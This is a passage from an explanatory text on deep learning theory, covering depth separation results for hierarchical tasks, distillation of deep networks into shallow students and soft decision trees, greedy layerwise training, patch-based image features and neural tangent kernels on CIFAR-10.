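| One hidden layer | a cubic approximation in the 100 hidden features | the next terms, of degree six, at a trillion |
| Two hidden layers | the whole function | |

This example separates the effects of feature learning and depth. Training the single hidden layer reduces the number of examples needed to start learning from 100 million to a million. Adding a second hidden layer removes the remaining obstacle without requiring more examples.

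The limit for the fixed kernel is a theorem, but the limit for one hidden layer comes from a heuristic argument. For two hidden layers, Dandi and colleagues proved that a network can learn a class of such targets. Their theorem requires Gaussian inputs and hidden features that all have equal weight in h. It also requires the outer function to have a linear component and no components of degree two up to the degree of P, and P to have a quadratic component. The tanh in the example has a cubic component, so strictly the example falls outside the theorem.

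The training procedure in the proof is also unusual. It trains the first layer for a set number of steps on fresh batches of data, rescaling each unit's weights to length one. It then resets the second layer and updates it with one large step, adjusted for correlations between the features. Finally, it fits the output weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. For deeper hierarchies, Dandi and colleagues proved only that a network can learn the next level once it has perfectly recovered the levels below.

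Simulations suggest that these restrictions matter less in practice. When its layers were trained one after another with ordinary gradient descent, the network with two hidden layers reached a lower error than the theoretical minimum for any network with one hidden layer at that number of examples. The reduction to fewer variables also appeared when all layers were trained together by backpropagation.

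### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta and colleagues designed a task that resembles images and language more closely, because its inputs have parts within parts. A picture of a person contains a face, a face contains eyes, and eyes consist of edges. Their random hierarchy model also generates data from the whole down to the parts. It replaces a class label with one of m possible short sequences of s symbols for that label, then replaces each symbol with one of m possible sequences of s lower-level symbols. After L rounds, the sequence has d = sᴸ symbols. The learner receives only this final sequence and the label.

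The alternatives for a symbol are synonyms, because swapping one for another doesn't change the label. No group of symbols has two meanings, so a learner that knew the rules could work back to the label without error. But the rules are random, and the learner has to discover them from examples.

The number of different inputs grows extremely fast with the number of rounds. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need only about n_c · mᴸ examples, where n_c is the number of classes. For eight classes, eight alternatives per symbol and groups of two, with eight symbols at every level, the formulas give these numbers:

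| Rounds | Input length | Possible inputs | Examples for a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 281 trillion | 32,768 |

In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, a network with one hidden layer had to train on a fixed share of all possible inputs even to reduce its error to 70% of what guessing would give. They tested this only for two rounds with groups of two, though with vocabularies of several sizes. It is an extrapolation that, for longer inputs, a shallow network would soon need more examples than anyone could collect.

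The formula for deep networks has a simple explanation. Synonyms have the same meaning, so at any given position they occur equally often in each class. A learner can therefore detect them by counting, provided that two conditions hold: groups with different meanings must have noticeably different frequencies, and the learner must have enough examples to measure those frequencies. With v symbols at each level, there are m·v meaningful groups. The relative difference in frequency between groups with different meanings is about

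(mᴸ / (m·v))^(−1/2)

With P training examples, only about P / (n_c · m · v) of them belong to a given class and have a given group at a given position. The relative error in the measured frequency is therefore about

(P / (n_c · m · v))^(−1/2)

The two are equal when P = n_c · mᴸ, which is the number the experiments found.

Cagnetta and colleagues also tested the networks' internal representations by replacing groups of symbols with synonyms. They compared the resulting change in each layer's activity with the difference between two unrelated inputs. When trained on few examples, the network responded differently to synonyms. At about n_c · mᴸ examples, its later layers stopped responding to the swaps and its test error fell. Swaps at level l stopped affecting activity from layer l + 1 onwards, so the layers followed the hierarchy that had generated the data.

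Depth alone was not enough to learn the task. Deep networks failed when they were trained so that their features hardly changed, even when their architecture matched the hierarchy exactly. A network trained this way behaves like a fixed kernel, called the neural tangent kernel. Deep networks also failed when Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that made every group equally common in every class. Even with more than 90% of all possible inputs in the training set, these networks did little better than guessing on the rest.

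Counting might even need fewer examples than gradient descent. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated that a clustering method could find the lowest-level synonyms with √n_c times fewer examples than their deep networks needed, where n_c is the number of classes. With eight classes, that is almost three times fewer. One could then replace each group with its meaning and repeat the process on the shorter sequence. This would still be a deep computation, but each step would produce a list of synonyms that a person could read.

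It is uncertain how far this carries over to real data. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that learning CIFAR-10 should take 1,000 to 30,000 examples if each feature has 5 to 15 alternatives and there are three rounds, which they find comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has measured those two parameters in photographs, and the range is so wide that the agreement is only weak evidence. Real images are also noisy and ambiguous, and their parts vary in position.

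### A proof for the random hierarchy model

The estimate for deep networks came from experiments and an approximate calculation. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn random hierarchy models from about mᴸ examples, ignoring factors that grow more slowly.

The network learns one layer at a time, starting at the input. Each layer takes a group of s symbols and applies a large set of fixed random sine waves, which together approximate a Gaussian kernel. A trained linear map then predicts the label from this one group. Because no single group determines the label, the map can at best estimate the probability of each label given the group. These probabilities are almost the same for synonyms and different for other groups. The next layer takes them as its input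 symbols and repeats the procedure on a sequence that is s times shorter.

Each layer of this network is a simple model on its own, a linear predictor on fixed random features. Fitting the linear map is a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor solution. A fixed kernel on the whole input would have to allow for every combination of symbols, but each layer has to distinguish only the groups at its own level. The features change between layers because the network learns which groups mean the same thing.

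The proof assumes that the network's designer knows s and has built the network to match the hierarchy. Every symbol must have the same number of alternatives, no group may be too rare, and groups with different meanings must lead to sufficiently different label probabilities. Ren and colleagues showed that random rules very probably satisfy this last condition if the task's designer balances them slightly and the hierarchy grows in a certain way with input length. Unlike ordinary training, theirs uses only the first group at each level and new examples for every layer. Ren and colleagues did not prove that shallow networks fail, so that half of the comparison remains a conjecture.

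### Constant and logarithmic depth

In July 2026, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved both halves for a different task. Its inputs are d numbers that are each +1 or −1, as in the groups-of-four example, and d is a power of two. The target function multiplies inputs in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on until it has the product of all inputs. It adds up the products from every level. With eight inputs, one such function is

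f = (1/√3) · [(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈)/2 + (x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈)/√2 + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈]

The weights make each level contribute equally to the variation in f. The learner doesn't know which inputs form pairs.

The proof that shallow networks fail shows that any network in a certain class is close to a polynomial whose terms each multiply far fewer than √d of the d inputs. At least a third of the variation in f comes from products of √d or more inputs, and such a polynomial can't capture any of it. When d is large enough, every network in the class therefore has a typical error of at least a quarter of f's typical size. The class allows any fixed number of layers, not just one, and a number of units that grows as any fixed power of d.

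A network whose depth grows with the logarithm of d, the number of inputs, can learn the function by building larger products from smaller ones. Its first layer tests all pairs of inputs and keeps those that are correlated with the label. The next layer tests pairs of everything found so far. With 1,024 inputs, the required depth is modest because the base-two logarithm is only 10. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible products, but the network never has to test more than about 2.1 million pairs in one layer. This method doesn't work for the groups-of-four task, because no smaller product was correlated with the label there.

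The proof covers only shallow networks with smooth nonlinearities such as tanh, which excludes ReLUs because they have a corner. It also limits how large the weights can be, so it doesn't rule out shallow networks with very large weights. The trained deep network can be rewritten to meet both restrictions, so they don't favour it.

Training again departs from normal practice. The procedure goes through the layers in order and adjusts each weight once, one at a time. It then sets small weights to zero, which removes useless products. Adjusting weights one at a time also prevents duplicates, because once one weight has accounted for a product, no error remains for a second copy to correct.

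It is an open question whether ordinary end-to-end training would learn the same functions. The main theorem of Dandi and colleagues and the proof for random hierarchy models are both about networks trained one layer at a time. So these theorems support the view that a learner needs several levels of learned features for some hierarchical tasks, but they don't show that it has to learn all the levels at once.

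## Training shallow models to imitate deep ones

The tasks in these theorems are artificial. Researchers have used distillation to test whether tasks with real speech and images need depth. They train a deep network, the teacher, on labelled examples, then train a shallow model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs.

When a shallow model trained on labels does worse than a deep network, either no setting of its weights would do as well or training failed to find one that would. Distillation, which trains the shallow model to imitate the deep network's outputs, helps separate these cases because those outputs carry more information than labels. If the shallow model becomes as accurate as the deep network, good weights must exist. If it doesn't, they may still exist, and a better training method might find them.

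### Learning from a teacher's raw scores

A network that classifies inputs computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and converts these scores into probabilities the way Bengio's language model does.

Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained students on the logits instead of the probabilities. For T training inputs, their students minimised

L = (1/2T) Σₜ ‖g(xₜ) − zₜ‖²

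where g(xₜ) is the student's list of scores for input t and zₜ is the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher gives three classes logits of 10, 20 and 30, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995. If a student gives the first class a logit of 15 instead of 10, that class's probability is still below one in a million, so training on probabilities does almost nothing to correct the mistake. But the squared error on that logit is 5² = 25, so a student trained on logits also has to learn how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. For example, it has to learn that a certain truck looks more like a car than like a frog, which the label "truck" doesn't show.

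### Shallow students on speech

Ba and Caruana first trained networks to identify phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, in a collection of recorded speech called TIMIT. Their teacher was an ensemble of nine deep convolutional networks, whose logits they averaged. The students had one hidden layer and no convolution. They had no unlabelled recordings, so they trained the students on the same 1.1 million inputs as the teacher, with the teacher's logits in place of the labels.

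| Model | Trained on | Parameters | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers | labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Deep convolutional network | labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Ensemble of nine such networks (teacher) | labels | 125 million | 18.5% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | teacher's logits | 12 million | 21.6% |
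| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | teacher's logits | 180 million | 20.0% |

A shallow network with 400,000 hidden units did no better than one with 8,000 when both were trained on labels. Training the smaller network to match the logits of a teacher ensemble lowered its error by 1.5 points, to slightly below that of a network with three hidden layers and as many parameters. So its size had not kept it from matching the deeper network. The larger network, when also trained on the logits, came within half a point of a single convolutional network, but neither shallow network matched the ensemble.

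Ba and Caruana suggest several reasons why a teacher helps. It can correct wrong labels, and it gives softer targets where the right answer is hard to learn from the examples. It also supplies 183 informative numbers per input, instead of a label's single 1 among zeros. Shallow networks trained on labels began to overfit before they became accurate, and the teacher's richer targets reduced the overfitting. Students of a fixed size also improved when they had better teachers, so the students had probably not reached the limit of what they could represent.

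The comparison favours the shallow networks in two ways. The inputs were hand-designed measurements of the energy at different pitches, so the shallow networks didn't have to learn from raw sound. They were also trained to imitate an ensemble, while the deep networks they matched were trained on labels. A deep network trained to imitate the same ensemble might have done better than both.

In preliminary trials on CIFAR-10, where the inputs were pixels, networks without convolution did badly at any depth. Ba and Caruana therefore put one convolutional layer before the student's hidden layer, giving it two learned nonlinear layers. They also added a million unlabelled pictures to the training set. The student reached 85.8% accuracy, while the same design trained on labels reached 78.2%. Its teacher, an ensemble of four deep networks, reached 89.0%, and a single deep network reached 88.0% with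 about a thirtieth of the student's parameters.

### Students with and without convolution

*Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a stronger teacher and a limit on the student's size. This time the researchers, who again included Caruana, concluded that the networks do need to be deep and convolutional.

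They knew that a failure would mean little if they had trained the students badly, so they tuned each type of student by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. These settings included the learning rate and the width of each layer. They tuned the teachers the same way. They trained 129 deep networks, the best of which scored 92.8%, and combined 16 of them into an ensemble that scored 93.8%. They then made randomly cropped, mirrored and recoloured copies of the training pictures, enough for 160 passes through the data, and stored the ensemble's logits for each copy. All students saw the same copies in the same order.

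The table gives the accuracy of the students at three sizes and of similar networks trained on labels. Each convolutional student had one ordinary hidden layer after its convolutional layers.

| Student | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million | 10 million, trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, no convolution | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% | |
| 2 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% | |
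| 5 hidden layers, no convolution | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% | |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% | 84.6% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 91.2% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

Convolution made the largest difference. At the largest size, the student with one convolutional layer was 13 points more accurate than the student with two ordinary hidden layers, although both had two learned nonlinear layers. Without convolution, adding hidden layers beyond two or three lowered accuracy.

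Among the convolutional students, depth mattered more than size. A student with two convolutional layers and a million parameters slightly outperformed one with a single convolutional layer and 31.6 million parameters. Distillation helped the shallowest students most. At 10 million parameters, it raised the accuracy of the student with one convolutional layer by 2.7 points and that of the student with four by less than a point. So training on labels accounts for part of the shallow networks' disadvantage, but a gap of about five points between these two students remained after distillation.

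That gap seems to have arisen because the shallow students had trouble fitting the teacher's function, and probably not because they overfitted. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, usually reduce overfitting, but in preliminary trials both lowered the students' accuracy by several points.

The limit on parameters is a serious restriction, because the universal approximation theorem guarantees success only if the hidden layer can be arbitrarily large. It affects networks without convolution most. A convolutional detector that covers 5 × 5 pixels in three colours has 75 weights, and the network reuses them at all 28 × 28 = 784 positions. An ordinary hidden layer needs a separate unit for each position, with 3,072 weights per unit, or 2.4 million weights for this one detector. A hundred such detectors would need 240 million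 weights, far above the limit. Urban and colleagues tried some students with 100 million parameters and found modest gains for the convolutional ones, but their results for the non-convolutional ones were too preliminary to be conclusive.

The experiment also covers only one small dataset. Urban and colleagues had begun tests on ImageNet and thought the shallow models were unlikely to succeed there. Because the students learned to match only the teacher's logits, even the most accurate students may represent pictures quite differently from the teacher.

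### Later tests of convolution and attention

More data can make up for missing convolution. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained networks without convolution on CIFAR-10 for up to 5,000 passes. The best reached 75.4% accuracy, close to Urban and colleagues' best non-convolutional student, while a standard convolutional network reached 93.2%. They then pre-trained a larger version on about 12 million labelled images from an extended ImageNet collection, and it reached 94.2% after further training on CIFAR-10. A non-convolutional network can therefore represent a function as accurate as the ensemble's. But this one had twelve blocks of layers and 124 million parameters, so the result doesn't show that a shallow network could do the same.

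In *Rethinking Attention*, Bozic, Dordevic and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of a shallow student to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers update each word's vector with a weighted sum of information from other words, and the weights depend on the words. Self-attention works within one sentence. In translation, cross-attention also lets each word of the translation use information from the original sentence.

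Bozic and colleagues trained a small transformer to translate between English and French or German. They recorded what went into and came out of each attention layer, trained a network with one hidden layer to reproduce this, and put it in the attention layer's place. Translation quality is given as a BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 1. These are averages over the four directions of translation, with the largest replacement networks:

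| Layers replaced | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 0.287 |
| Self-attention in the half that reads the original | 0.286 |
| All self-attention | 0.280 |
| Cross-attention only | 0.117 |
| All attention | 0.118 |

One hidden layer was enough to imitate self-attention, but not cross-attention. The largest replacements each had 41 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in the original attention layer, and could handle sentences of at most 50 words. According to Bozic and colleagues, current methods can't train such a network from scratch, so here too a teacher made it possible to reach weights that ordinary training doesn't find.

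This test comes closer to matching representations than the CIFAR-10 experiments, because the replacements had to reproduce activity inside the network. But an attention layer is only one step of a deep computation, and the transformer was still deep after the replacement. The result shows that a shallow network can replace some of the steps, but it doesn't show whether one could replace all of them.

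### Distillation into a decision tree

A shallow student with thousands of hidden units is no easier to read than its teacher. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, chose a student that people can follow. At each branching point i of their tree, a weighted sum of the inputs determines the probability of going right:

pᵢ(x) = σ(x · wᵢ + bᵢ)

Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of the branches leading to it. Each leaf stores one set of class probabilities, which is the same for every input. Because the branch probabilities change smoothly, gradient descent can adjust the whole tree at once, whereas the usual method for decision trees chooses one split at a time. After training, the tree uses only the most probable leaf, so the explanation for an answer is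 the list of weighted sums on the path to that leaf. In a tree of depth 8, the path includes eight of the 255 sums.

| Task | Tree trained on labels | Tree after distillation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Outcome of Connect Four games | 78.63% | 80.60% | |
| Capital letters, from numerical measurements | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

Distillation improved the tree on all three tasks. On digits, it closed about half the gap to the network, although the tree still made four times as many mistakes. On letters, it closed only a sixth of the gap.

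Some of the branching points are easy to interpret. In a smaller tree for digits, the branching point that separates 3s from 8s tests for ink in the two places where a stroke would close the 3 into an 8. The first branching point in the Connect Four tree separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. But the test at each branching point assigns a weight to every pixel or square, which makes it much harder to check than a test such as "age over 65".

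Frosst and Hinton did not try to preserve the network's representation. They describe the tree as relying on hierarchical decisions instead of hierarchical features. Each test works directly on the input and can't build on features that earlier tests computed. This is partly why the tree is readable, and probably partly why it is less accurate than the network. Another reason is that each branching point divides the data, so the lower ones learn from few examples. A teacher could help by labelling large amounts of new data.

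A student can also learn from the network's hidden layers. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that uses these layers to convert a network into a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than any known method for learning such a tree from examples or from the network's outputs. The algorithm relies on the hidden layers encoding the tree's intermediate steps linearly, so it works for networks that already compute something like a tree.

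### Building a deep network from shallow problems

In the theorems about hierarchical tasks, networks learned one layer at a time. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, tested whether this works on photographs. They trained a network with one convolutional layer and a linear classifier to predict the labels. They discarded the classifier, froze the layer, and used its output as the input for another network of the same kind. Each step is a shallow learning problem, and no error signal reaches the earlier layers.

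On CIFAR-10, a chain of five such steps reached 88.3% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the same network trained end-to-end. On ImageNet, a network with one hidden layer got only 12.3% of pictures right with its first guess, but a chain of eight did slightly better than AlexNet.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy, one guess | Five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors with a linear classifier | fixed features | 54.3% | 74.3% |
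| AlexNet | end-to-end | 56.5% | 79.1% |
| Eight convolutional layers | one layer at a time | 58.1% | 79.7% |
| VGG-11 | one layer at a time, looking ahead | 67.6% | 88.0% |
| VGG-11 | end-to-end | 67.9% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-152 | end-to-end | 78.3% | 94.1% |

"Looking ahead" means that each layer was trained with two more hidden layers between it and the linear classifier. Belilovsky and colleagues discarded these extra layers afterwards. A layer trained directly under a linear classifier is pushed to separate the classes immediately. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, this made early layers more useful to a linear classifier but later layers less useful. With the extra layers, early layers could keep information that becomes useful only after further processing.

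These results separate the effect of depth from that of joint training. A single learned layer did very badly on ImageNet, and stacking more layers raised accuracy enormously, even though each layer learned without any signal from later layers of the finished network. This suggests that a network needs several levels of learned features to classify photographs well, but that a network like VGG-11 hardly needs to learn them together. The finished network is still deep, so it is not a simple model, but theorists understand each step of its training much better than they understand end-to-end training. ResNet-152 was far more accurate than any of the layerwise networks, and Belilovsky and colleagues did not test their method on designs of that kind.

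Training all layers jointly usually keeps some advantage over training them one at a time. *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (2024) attributes this to layers taking on different roles when they learn together. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (Mansur and Zylberberg, 2026) suggests that the size of the advantage depends on the width of the layers. Mansur and Zylberberg trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures without labels, by rewarding similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture. They then classified each test picture by the labels of the training pictures with the most similar representations.

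In narrow networks, end-to-end training was clearly better. Making a four-layer network 32 times wider raised accuracy by 14.8 points with layerwise training and by 8.0 points with end-to-end training, and the wide layerwise network was more accurate in all three runs. This was partly because end-to-end accuracy declined late in training. In one run it peaked at 77.4% and ended at 75.4%, while the layerwise network peaked at 78.3% and stayed near that level. End-to-end training still reached a lower value of the training objective, but that objective is not quite the same as the accuracy Mansur and Zylberberg measured. With eight layers, the layerwise networks nearly caught up but remained slightly below the end-to-end ones.

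Language models seem to depend more on joint training. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) divided transformers into two or four blocks of layers and trained each block to predict the next token through its own temporary output layers. For models with 125 million parameters, perplexity was 16.0 with end-to-end training and 18.2 with the simplest version of four-block training. The first block alone predicted almost as well as the whole stack. Moon and colleagues call this representation myopia, meaning that each block learns to predict the next token itself and does little to prepare features for the blocks after it.

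Predicting more than the next token helped here too. The best four-block version gave each temporary output its own transformer layer and trained the first block to predict the token after next as well. With 400 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 11.9, compared with 11.2 for end-to-end training. Training the later blocks to predict two tokens as well made the result worse. Moon and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Their blocks had at least three layers each, so training a language model one layer at a time might raise perplexity considerably more. The effect of model size is also unclear for larger models. Between 125 and 400 million parameters, the gap to end-to-end training shrank with four blocks but grew slightly in two of the three versions with two blocks.

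## Fixed kernels and one-layer features on images

In the distillation and layerwise experiments, labels or a teacher's scores shaped every layer of the model. Other image classifiers build their features without labels and use labels only to learn how to weight those features. On CIFAR-10, the best of these classifiers are more accurate than past results with hand-designed features would suggest.

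### One layer of image patches

Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, built such a model from small pieces of the training pictures. With the settings that worked best on CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. The program samples many random patches of 6 × 6 pixels. With three colours, each patch is a list of 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 numbers.
2. It subtracts each patch's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes differences in brightness and contrast.
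3. It whitens the patches. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so smooth shading accounts for most of the variation between patches. Whitening transforms the 108 numbers so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, which gives fine edges as much weight as shading.
4. It finds K typical patches, called centroids, by k-means clustering. This method assigns each patch to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its patches, and repeats.
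5. It encodes every patch of a picture by comparing it with all the centroids.
6. It adds up the codes within each quarter of the picture, which is called pooling, and gives the sums to a linear classifier.

The usual code in step 5 is 1 for the nearest centroid and 0 for all others, as with visual words. Coates and colleagues got better results with a softer one:

fₖ = max(0, μ − zₖ)

Here zₖ is the patch's distance to centroid k, and μ is its average distance to all centroids. If the distances to four centroids are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5 and the code is 3, 1, 0, 0. About half of the numbers are zero, but the 1 still shows that the patch resembles the second centroid a little.

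A CIFAR-10 image has 27 × 27 = 729 overlapping patches of this size. With 1,600 centroids, this gives more than a million numbers per image, which pooling reduces to 4 × 1,600 = 6,400.

With 4,000 centroids, this model reached 79.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than any earlier published result, including those of deep networks. Coates and colleagues also tried three more elaborate ways of learning features without labels, but the choice of method mattered less than using many features and encoding a patch at every pixel. Whitening was crucial for the clustering methods. On whitened patches, k-means produced sharp, localised edge detectors much like those that small neural networks learned from the same data.

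### Random patches as features

Perhaps the clustering isn't needed either. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, separated the choice of reference patches, called the dictionary, from the rule that encodes new patches. Their simplest encoder multiplies the whitened patch x with each dictionary entry d, number by number, adds up the products, and subtracts a threshold α:

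f = max(0, d · x − α)

A second feature does the same with −d. This is exactly a convolutional layer of ReLUs whose weights are image patches.

They combined nine dictionaries with several encoders. These are some of the CIFAR-10 accuracies, measured on held-out parts of the training set with 1,600 dictionary entries:

| Dictionary | Usual encoder | Threshold encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 70.5% | 73.2% |
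| Random patches from the training pictures | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| Entries from a variant of k-means | 71.4% | 78.9% |
| Entries trained to rebuild a patch from at most ten of them | 75.3% | 79.4% |

With the threshold encoder, replacing a dictionary of noise with randomly sampled image patches added 4.9 points, and the best trained dictionary added only 1.3 more. Changing the encoder while keeping the k-means dictionary added 7.5 points. So the features have to reflect what pieces of photographs look like, but random patches provide most of the gain from a better dictionary.

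On the official test set, random patches reached 79.1%, and a k-means dictionary with 6,000 entries reached 81.5%. Two deep networks from 2010 and 2011 had scored 78.9% and 80.5%. Stacking several layers of such features, learned without labels, raised accuracy only slightly, to 82.0%, in Coates and Ng's *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*.

Larger dictionaries brought diminishing returns. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites a later version of the method that scored 83.3% with 32,000 random patches and 84.2% with 256,000. Adding mirrored copies of the training images raised the larger model to 85.6%. Urban and colleagues' best shallow student, which had one convolutional layer and learned to imitate a teacher, had scored 87.7%. The two experiments differ in size and training, but they suggest that a single layer gains little from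 fitting its detectors to the task. AlexNet, which learned several layers from labels, reached about 89% on CIFAR-10.

### Why a very wide network behaves like a fixed kernel

A patch model differs from a deep network in depth, size, and feature learning, any of which could contribute to the gap between them. The neural tangent kernel allows a cleaner comparison between two models with the same layers and training data, only one of which learns features.

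Suppose a network's output for picture x is f(x), and gradient descent corrects an error e on a training picture x′. Each weight w moves by −η e ∂f(x′)/∂w, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the output for any other picture x changes by −η e K(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) · (∂f(x′)/∂w)

and the sum runs over all the weights. K measures how much a correction on one picture carries over to another, so it is a similarity function. In an ordinary network, the derivatives depend on the weights, and K therefore changes during training. This change reflects feature learning, because the network comes to treat different pictures as similar.

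In a very wide network, K hardly changes. Take a single hidden layer of m units with output

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · x)

where the weights start at random values of ordinary size. To raise the output by 1, each unit has to supply about 1/m of the change. Its activity reaches the output multiplied by roughly 1/√m, so that activity has to shift by only about 1/√m. With 10,000 units the shift is 0.01, and with a million it is 0.001. The output can go from wrong to right while every hidden unit responds to almost the same inputs as before training.

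As the width grows without limit, K stays constant throughout training and no longer depends on the random initial weights. If training minimises squared error in small enough steps, the trained network makes the same predictions as a kernel method with K as its fixed similarity function. Arthur Jacot and colleagues named this function the neural tangent kernel in 2018.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that a finite ReLU network, if wide enough, will very probably make a prediction arbitrarily close to the kernel's on any given test input, provided that a small multiplier keeps the network's initial output near zero. The width that the proof requires grows polynomially with the number of training examples.

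A related kernel describes a wide network in which only the last layer learns and the hidden layers keep their random weights. Its value K(x, x′) is the average of f(x) · f(x′) over random initializations. This last-layer kernel and the tangent kernel are both "deep" in the sense that their formulas follow the network's layers one by one, but both are fixed once the architecture is chosen.

### Networks compared with their own kernels

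Before 2019, researchers thought it infeasible to compute these kernels exactly for convolutional networks with pooling on all of CIFAR-10. Arora and colleagues found an efficient method and compared the tangent kernels with ordinary networks of the same architecture, which had 1,024 filters in each convolutional layer. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the networks without data augmentation or common aids such as dropout and weight decay.

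Half of the designs averaged each detector's response over the whole picture just before the classifier, a step called global average pooling. In the others, the classifier received the responses at every position separately.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
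| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel reached 77.43% accuracy, about ten points above the previous record for a fixed kernel on this dataset and 5.5 points below the matching network. The shallowest networks did worse than their kernels, perhaps because they were hard to train; the three-layer network without pooling never fit all its training images.

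Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 points but left the kernel's about the same. This fits the findings of Cagnetta and colleagues on artificial hierarchies, where deep networks benefited from their depth only if their features changed during training. With pooling, the pattern is less clear because the networks stopped improving after six layers.

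The gap between a network and its kernel also depends on how the network is trained. In a network of ordinary width, the random starting weights affect the final answers, whereas the kernel averages over them. Large learning rates and weight decay also make a network behave less like its kernel. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) varied these practices one by one on CIFAR-10.

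| Design | Network, plain training | Network, best with altered copies | Last-layer kernel, plain | Last-layer kernel, best with altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46–48% | 69.4% | 58.6% | 62.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 57–61% | 85.6% | 66.7% | 73.2% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80–81% | 86.7% | 78.0% | 84.8% |

Under plain training, the kernel beat the fully connected network by more than ten points. Lee and colleagues conclude that kernels outperform such networks. Without altered copies of the images in the training data, this held even after they tuned a single network's learning rate and weight decay and stopped its training early. But averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different random starting weights raised accuracy to about 58%, close to the kernel's, so the single networks had lost mainly because of random variation between runs. With cropped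 and mirrored copies added to the training data, a tuned network beat the best kernel by seven points.

The kernels couldn't use the altered copies as thoroughly as a network, which can train on a new copy of every picture in each pass. For a kernel, each copy enlarges the table of comparisons. Lee and colleagues instead fitted up to 50 kernel predictors, each to its own altered version of the data, and averaged their outputs.

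Convolutional networks without pooling give better evidence for feature learning. Combining weight decay with early stopping raised the accuracy of one version from 60.7% to 75.9%, without adding altered copies of the pictures to the training data. The kernels stayed below 70% on the same data. Early stopping normally just limits overfitting, but another experiment suggests these networks had also learned something the kernel can't represent. Lee and colleagues shifted the test pictures sideways. A very wide network, which should behave much like the kernel, lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected network, while a narrower one with weight decay lost much less. The narrower network had apparently learned to recognise objects in different positions.

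The last-layer kernel usually did slightly better than the tangent kernel, even though the tangent kernel corresponds to training every layer. So training the hidden layers brings no clear benefit when their features barely change.

### What people build into a kernel

The fixed kernels in these experiments incorporate a good deal of human knowledge about images, including that nearby pixels are related and that an object is the same wherever it appears. Li and colleagues' results show how much each of these design choices contributes.

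They first proved that a convolutional kernel with global average pooling makes the same predictions as the kernel without pooling would if its training set contained every picture at every possible shift. Pooling can thus have the effect of an enormous number of additional pictures without adding them to the training set. The proof assumes that whatever leaves the picture on one side reappears on the other, so a shifted picture of a horse may show its hindquarters on the left and its head on the right.

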